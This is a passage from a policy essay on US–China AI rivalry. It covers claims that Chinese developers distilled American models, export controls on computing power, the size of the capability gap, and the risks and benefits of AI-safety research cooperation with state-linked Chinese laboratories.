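Another of the agencies' claims cannot be right as written. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. The mistake doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

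The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a normal technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July, when they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

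The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The agencies consider it the "core" of the six companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation partly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence that the companies found distillation useful, but they don't establish how much worse the companies' models would have been without it. Training the same model with and without answers from American models would test this directly, but only the developers could do that. Both sides also have a motive for their claims, since Washington's case for restrictions is stronger if distillation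 explains most of China's progress, and Chinese developers would rather get credit for their own engineering.

### What happened when the models became harder to copy

A ban in a company's terms of service stops only customers who obey it or whom the company can identify. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic put more effort into technical safeguards against distillation. That April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued that distilled models might not keep their abilities as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

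Early signs suggest he was right. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on more effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A source close to Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work too.

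Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot then began to distil Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions were attractive substitutes. Two companies can therefore make distillation slower or more expensive, but they cannot prevent it while a competitor's model is nearly as good and easier to copy. The three agencies recommended that American companies share what they know about suspected campaigns, which would make it harder for a distiller to switch from one company's models to another's.

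Z.AI also found a partial substitute in its own engineering. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If so, this supports the people who credited Chinese engineering. But the company has a clear reason to promote GLM-5.4 while its flagship is late.

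### Withholding computing power

Computing power is harder to replace than a model's answers. Developers can save answers and reuse them, which they can't do with chip time. Several American companies sell models good enough to distil, but far fewer companies make the chips for training a leading model. A customer refused access to American models can also write its own training material, but it still needs chips to train a model.

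American export controls already limited sales of advanced chips to China, so some Chinese developers rented them in other countries. A Commerce Department rule closed much of that route on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China. Like Anthropic's ban, the rule covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips.

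Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models. Unnamed people familiar with the company told Reuters that if it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. That would delay its next model, Kimi K4, until around mid-2027. This forecast is for the worst case, and the rule requires licences rather than banning all sales.

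If the forecast is right, Moonshot would make two major releases in 24 months instead of four. But the number of releases is a crude measure of progress, because a company that releases models less often may improve each one more.

| | American companies' models | Computing power rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Who withholds it | OpenAI and Anthropic | The US government, through licences |
| Moonshot's alternatives | Google's and Meta's models | Data centres in Europe, and possibly Chinese chips |
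| Reported effect on Z.AI | Part of the reason GLM-5.5 missed November | Could delay GLM-5.5 to early 2027 or later |
| Forecast for Moonshot | No figure | Six months between major releases becomes a year or more |

Alternative sources of computing power are also less certain. Moonshot is trying to rent more in Europe, but the rule covers Chinese customers of data centres there too. It also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI is better placed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

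Restricted chips also reach China despite export controls. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, says Chinese companies and China's military now hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. Still, somebody has to buy, ship and power a chip, whereas a model's answers can be copied for almost nothing.

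The rule may also help American developers directly. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are looking for American customers to replace their Chinese ones. If they succeed, some of the computing power that Moonshot loses will go to its competitors.

### How far behind Chinese models are

People often measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months ago the best American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described the gap as narrowing, and Axios considered Kimi K3 just about as good as American technology. By late November the forecasts had reversed, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible gap of up to nine months.

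These assessments are hard to compare because Shen's ranking and Axios's verdict describe particular models at a particular time, while Ahmed's figure describes what may happen. A distilled model may also do better on a benchmark than in ordinary use if its developer trained it on answers to questions like those in the benchmark. A comparison of public models also leaves out any that companies haven't released.

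The gap narrowed during the two years after OpenAI's block, but it might have narrowed faster without the block, so the narrowing doesn't show that the access bans had no effect. Chinese developers were also improving their algorithms and attracting customers at home, and the size of the gap depended partly on how fast American companies advanced.

If the gap now widens, that wouldn't show that the bans worked either, because Chinese developers are losing chips and access to American models at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes. Some are also on the Entity List, which appears to have reduced patenting by listed companies. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* attributed such delays to the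 chip limits.

A difference-in-differences study would need similar developers who lost only one of the two inputs. European developers kept both, so comparing them with Chinese developers would measure the combined effect. Comparing Moonshot with Z.AI might help more. Both face the safeguards against distillation, but Moonshot depends more on rented foreign chips. If Moonshot slows much more than Z.AI in 2027, computing power is the more likely cause, although with only two companies, a single failed training run could produce the same result.

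### Self-reliance against a few months' lead

Opponents of closure expect it to strengthen Chinese developers in the long run. The Chinese experts quoted in Global Times said American restrictions would not halt China's technological progress. When OpenAI left China, Chinese companies gained customers whose revenue could fund better models and whose use could reveal weaknesses in existing ones.

The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers offered some support for this view, warning that relying too much on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. If they are right, cutting Chinese developers off from American models could slow them now but make them more independent.

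But China was pursuing self-reliance before either company's ban, and American limits on chips gave it a much stronger reason to continue, so the access bans probably added little to that effort. The computing rule could add more. If it pushes Moonshot to train on Chinese chips, Chinese chipmakers will gain money and experience, and could eventually deprive Washington of its most effective restriction.

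Supporters of closure care more about the next few years. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic urged tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through distillation. If AI is improving quickly, even a few months could matter. For example, software companies could use that time to fix the flaws a new model can find, before every hacker has access to an open-weight model with the same ability. Delaying a Chinese open-weight model delays both its harmful and its beneficial uses everywhere.

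For access to models, this argument seems somewhat stronger than the one about self-reliance, but only since the companies began to enforce their bans. From mid-2024 to mid-2026 the bans probably gained very little time. The safeguards may now be gaining some weeks or months, as long as Google and Meta do not provide the access that other companies withhold. How much this improves safety depends on what American developers do with the time. In its 2025 notice Anthropic called for rigorous testing of models for national security risks, but it did not promise to use a longer lead for testing rather than for building the next model sooner.

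## Safety research with China's state-linked laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have closed their models to Chinese developers, but Western and Chinese researchers still work together on AI safety. Some Chinese partners are state-linked, and the US government has blacklisted one of them for supporting China's army. The invitation in the opening example to join a two-year project on tests for dangerous abilities could plausibly come from such a partner.

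### What there is to refuse

Researchers in both countries write joint papers, though these make up a shrinking share of each country's AI research. Leading scientists also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and sign joint statements. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice, called for independent research on verification. In July 2025 Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that asked for red lines and for AI that is safe by design, according to the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests models and reports on Chinese safety policy.

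Larger groups write surveys of the field. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a conference that May and includes a Huawei employee among its participants.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, both builds models and tests them for risks. In February 2025 it joined the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua and others in founding the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to Tsinghua University. The association is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that the association had no dedicated staff or budget as of October 2025.

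The two governments have also begun talking. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, which looked likely to end a two-year freeze, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). In September they announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The governments also plan to exchange good practices for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But as of 17 November they had not announced a date for that month's session, who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Researchers can decline to advise these talks but cannot call them off.

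### The listing of the Beijing academy

On 25 March 2025, the US Commerce Department put the academy on the Entity List, the month after the academy helped found the safety association. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses the academy of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American products to support China's military modernisation. It also says the academy had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but does not name any.

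Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that the academy called the listing a mistake. Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, for the state newspaper China Daily, that the academy also said its research was publicly accessible and that it took part in safety dialogues. Neither point answers the accusation, because an army can use public research and an institute can work on both safety and weapons.

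The listing restricts trade by requiring a licence for everything subject to American export rules, including some items made abroad, and the department presumes it will refuse one. As in MIT's case, research meant for open publication is generally exempt, so an American can still write a paper with the academy's scientists. Elmgren and colleagues point out that the list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but that its exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. For example, an American who emails the academy an unpublished test of hacking ability may not know whether this counts as an export.

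That uncertainty probably deters more people than the rule itself. The academy had been an important host for safety exchanges. Its annual conference included a safety forum with foreign speakers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it was closely involved in IDAIS, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Elmgren and colleagues think the listing is sure to have a chilling effect, but nobody seems to have counted the visits, talks or papers that the academy lost. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China in 2026 that people worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. The China Initiative and visa rules also contribute to that fear, which extends well beyond one academy.

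Safety exchanges continued overall. Scientists signed the Shanghai Consensus four months after the listing, and a Huawei employee attended the Singapore meeting even though Huawei is also on the Entity List. Some of the academy's hosting role may have moved to Shanghai.

There is no public evidence on whether the listing slowed the academy's defence work, but it did give Washington something to trade. Chinese contacts at a Shanghai conference in 2026 said that removal from the list was the goodwill signal they most wanted, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). American officials may find it hard to offer removal, because the committee that runs the list adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

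### Safety work that also makes models stronger

Some safety techniques also make a model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. The model then gives dangerous advice less often, but it also follows instructions better, which is much of what makes a chatbot useful.

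Tests can help developers too. To find out how dangerous a model could be, a tester has to draw out its best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some reasoning models. A demanding test also gives developers a target. A team that wanted a model to carry out cyberattacks could measure its progress with a good test of hacking ability.

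Armies particularly want reliable AI. Research that made models more reliable would weaken Dario Amodei's reason for keeping Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare, and any similar objection in China. By contrast, a method for checking how much computing power a data centre has used, or a common form for reporting accidents, does little to improve anyone's models.

### Which research areas carry the least risk

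Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research against four risks of working with a rival:

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a partner chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
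| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

These risk ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and none is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so a low rating does not show that a project is worthwhile. Protocols are rated safest because they consist mostly of what both sides already know. A laboratory therefore loses very little when a foreign expert declines to help write them.

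Verification requires more trust. A partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built system and use it to fake compliance later. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find bugs would make this harder. Inspectors might also see things they shouldn't, such as a data centre's security systems. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by limiting the resolution of the sensors countries could use to photograph each other's territory.

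The risk of working together on evaluations depends heavily on what is being tested. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers reveals few secrets, but testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon may require specialist knowledge that neither government wants to share.

No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared. But the think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Americans should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, not just by how far behind it is. By that stricter standard, a joint project that improved both countries' models equally would be dangerous even though the gap stayed the same. Bucknall and colleagues also count this as a risk but rate it as small in all four areas.

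### Has contact changed what Chinese laboratories do?

The clearest change came in July 2025, when Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for monitoring and managing severe risks from advanced models, along with tests based on it of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues say Chinese evaluators had previously paid limited attention to dangers such as deception by models and the spread of biological and other weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the Shanghai laboratory's choice of risks and methods had moved closer to American and British practice. The laboratory also used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software.

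This is good evidence that Western methods reached a Chinese state laboratory, but weaker evidence that personal contact was necessary. Anyone can download Inspect, so the laboratory could have used it without meeting any British researchers. A framework also describes what a laboratory intends to do, and Elmgren and colleagues report no case in which the laboratory held back a model because of a test.

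Companies' promises are even weaker evidence. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that closely resembled those that developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May. By October 2025, according to Elmgren and colleagues, none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled those commitments, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. A reader commented that their article was misleading and that DeepSeek and other companies had disclosed in July how they were carrying out the Chinese commitments.

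Contact may have done more to build institutions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the safety association to a small group of Chinese scientists who were already worried about AI in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures later took part in international events such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Contact may have helped the first group win official support, though it probably did not give them their concerns.

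Several Chinese developers became more careful in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance created a safety department, and Moonshot curbed offensive cyber uses of Kimi. But Concordia AI found in May that safety against loss of control had stagnated while safeguards against misuse improved.

Domestic pressure could explain much of the improvement. CAICT, a state think tank, has invited companies to submit their models for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Asia Society reports that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules rather than as a research priority. If so, foreign researchers may have most influence through the people who write the rules. One of them is the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who chairs a national standards group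 on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. An institute of the police ministry is the group's vice-chair.

### The nuclear laboratories in the 1990s

American and Chinese laboratories have cooperated on a more dangerous technology before. In the mid-1990s Los Alamos and other American weapons laboratories began working with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They exchanged methods for guarding and tracking nuclear material and for verifying arms control, and in 1998 they demonstrated a system for protecting such material at an institute in Beijing. The exchanges ended soon afterwards, when a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

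The accusations were mainly about espionage, and there is no clear public evidence that China obtained a warhead design through the joint work. It is also unclear how much the Chinese weapons laboratory changed its own practice after a few years of contact. In the 2000s the two countries resumed work on nuclear security, mostly through China's civilian nuclear agency, and they opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016. The weapons laboratories do not seem to have regained their earlier contact.

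A spying scandal could end a joint AI project just as suddenly, so a researcher should be wary of plans that need ten years to produce any influence. AI cooperation is riskier than nuclear security work in one respect, because a better test might help to build a stronger model, while a better lock on a plutonium store does not make a bomb more powerful.

### Co-writing a paper on evaluations

If a state-backed Chinese laboratory asked an American researcher to help write a paper on tests for dangerous AI abilities, she would help design the tests and decide which results to trust. If she refused, the laboratory could probably replace her within months with an evaluator in Britain, Singapore or China, although Chinese scientists who lost senior American partners found them hard to replace.

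The numbers that follow are assumptions, not estimates. The project takes 12 months with her, and she does 30% of the work. If she declines, the laboratory finds a substitute after 3 months who is 80% as good. The team then works at 70% of its planned speed for 3 months and at 94% after that, so it finishes in about 13.5 months and the tests arrive 1.5 months late. Suppose also that the methods in the paper would let the laboratory build its own models 1% faster. Waiting 1.5 months for them costs it about half a day of progress. Other assumptions give different delays:

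| | Substitute after 3 months, 80% as good | No substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the safety tests | 47 days | 156 days |
| Delay to the laboratory's models, if the methods speed up its work by 1% | 0.5 days | 1.6 days |
| Delay to its models, if they speed it up by 20% | 9 days | 31 days |

A good substitute shortens both delays but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If the methods speed up model-building by 1%, her refusal delays the tests by 100 days for each day it delays the laboratory's models. If they speed it up by 20%, it delays the tests by 5 days. Her decision should therefore depend less on who could replace her than on how much the methods help to build models.

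The decision to help a laboratory should also depend on whether it would act on the test results. If it would ignore them, delaying the tests does no harm, and delaying its models by even half a day is a reason to refuse.

A researcher who co-authors a paper with one of these laboratories can insist that it leave out techniques that draw out dangerous abilities, and she can read the final text before it is published. However, she cannot check what the laboratory does with the unpublished notes and code.

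### Hosting a visiting researcher

A visitor who spends a year in a safety research group would learn things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to spot a misleading result. If the group turns him down, he could look for a host in Europe or Singapore, though arranging a visa and funding might take most of a year. Many potential visitors probably never apply. A professor at an American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

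When a researcher hosts a visitor from a state-linked laboratory, how much capability leaks depends on what else her group does. A group that trains large models has unpublished code and methods, while one that studies accident reporting has little to protect. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor as an export, even inside the United States. She can enforce limits fairly well during the visit because she decides which projects and computers he may use, but she cannot know whether he works on safety or on weapons after he goes home.

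The visiting researcher might take a job abroad instead of going home, as many of Skoltech's researchers did. His old laboratory would then lose a skilled employee, and the visit would have slowed it more than a refusal. If he does return, he may one day run a safety team, but his host's influence on him is slow and personal, and he may have little say in what his laboratory builds. A Shanghai laboratory considering a visitor from a Pentagon supplier has to weigh the same possibilities.

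### Taking a paid post or a grant

She would contribute much more to the laboratory by taking a post there than by writing one paper. She would work for it full time, and it would normally choose her projects and own the results. If the army later found a use for her work, she might never hear of it. The laboratory could hire someone else, but few people have run safety tests at a leading AI company, so if she refused a senior post, it could stay unfilled for many months.

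The post would also give her the most influence, because she would see test results before publication and could object to releasing a dangerous model. But according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the people who can test models in both countries often lack the authority to act on what they find. She should therefore find out who can stop a release and whether that person would listen to her. A promise to keep her work away from the army is worth little if she cannot see the army's projects. Her only reliable sanction is to resign, and the laboratory would still have what she had already built.

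When a state-linked laboratory gives a researcher a grant, it pays for work at her own university. If she turns it down, the laboratory keeps the money and can offer it to someone else. If she accepts it and stays free to publish everything, the laboratory gains little advantage, because its competitors can read the same results. This was probably true of iFlytek's projects at MIT. The researcher can check for herself that she remains free to publish, because her own group does the work.

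A grant from a state-linked laboratory gives a researcher little influence over it, and she may hesitate to publish a bad result about its models if her students' salaries depend on the money. She should also check who is paying, since Huawei secretly funded an American research competition.

### Sharing safety tools or access to a model

An AI company can share safety software by publishing it, as Britain did with Inspect. The company cannot then choose who uses the software, but a program that only runs and records tests gives away little. Other free testing tools exist, so a Chinese laboratory would barely be affected if one company kept its own private. Publishing a filter that detects requests for help with weapons is riskier, because an attacker with a copy can practise getting round it.

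Access to a leading model is much riskier to give and much harder to replace, since only its developer can supply it. A thorough evaluation can take thousands of questions, so a tester may look to the company much like someone distilling the model. Even American rivals find such access difficult to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

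The company could avoid handing over any answers by running the Chinese laboratory's tests itself and returning only the scores. The laboratory would have to trust the company to report the scores honestly, and the company would see the tests, which might be sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure computing environments that keep test data private, which could reduce the second problem.

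The company can enforce terms for this kind of access more easily than a visitor's or an employee's promises, because it runs the model on its own computers and can cut off access at once. In return, it could ask the laboratory to run the company's tests on Chinese models. The director of Shanghai AI Laboratory has called for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, which suggests he might be interested. Anthropic would have to make an exception if its ban on Chinese-owned companies covered the partner.

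### Complicity, censorship and shared accidents

The case for refusing is strongest where the two partners mean different things by "safety". Asia Society reports that Chinese regulators concentrate on making AI systems follow the state's content rules and avoid politically sensitive topics. A technique that teaches a model to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas can also teach it to refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A researcher who improves that technique helps with both, and she cannot use a contract to limit her help to the first.

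Military use is a further reason to refuse. The US government says the Beijing academy, which hosts safety forums, has also built AI models for defence. If that is true, a researcher who objects can refuse to avoid being complicit, even if someone else would take their place. Working with famous foreigners can also make an institution look more committed to safety than it is. This is a concern because Elmgren and colleagues found that the Chinese safety association has taken little substantive action.

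Supporters of engagement reply that accidents and misuse cross borders. American companies increasingly run Chinese open-weight models, and a Chinese state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Better safeguards would protect people in both countries. Several Chinese contacts also told Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave laboratories less for safety tests. These contacts have an interest in saying so, but a developer short of chips may well cut testing before training.

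Contact also gives each side information about the other. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue safety talks help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Writing from Tsinghua, Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

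Talks may also establish norms. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and six months later the two countries' presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The meeting may have contributed to this agreement, but the timing does not prove it, and compliance is hard to verify.

Refusing to cooperate in one area can also make talks in another harder. According to an account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Beijing at first responded coldly to the Biden administration's proposal for safety talks, partly because of export controls. It later changed its mind while the controls were still in force, so the damage was not permanent.

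Someone who mainly wants to slow dangerous AI should usually give more weight to the subject of the research than to the partner's nationality. They have good reason to refuse to help a state-linked laboratory train models to obey more reliably, since an army or a censor could use the result directly. Refusing to work on a public standard for reporting accidents seems less likely to slow dangerous AI, and the new US-Chinese incident channel still needs such a standard.
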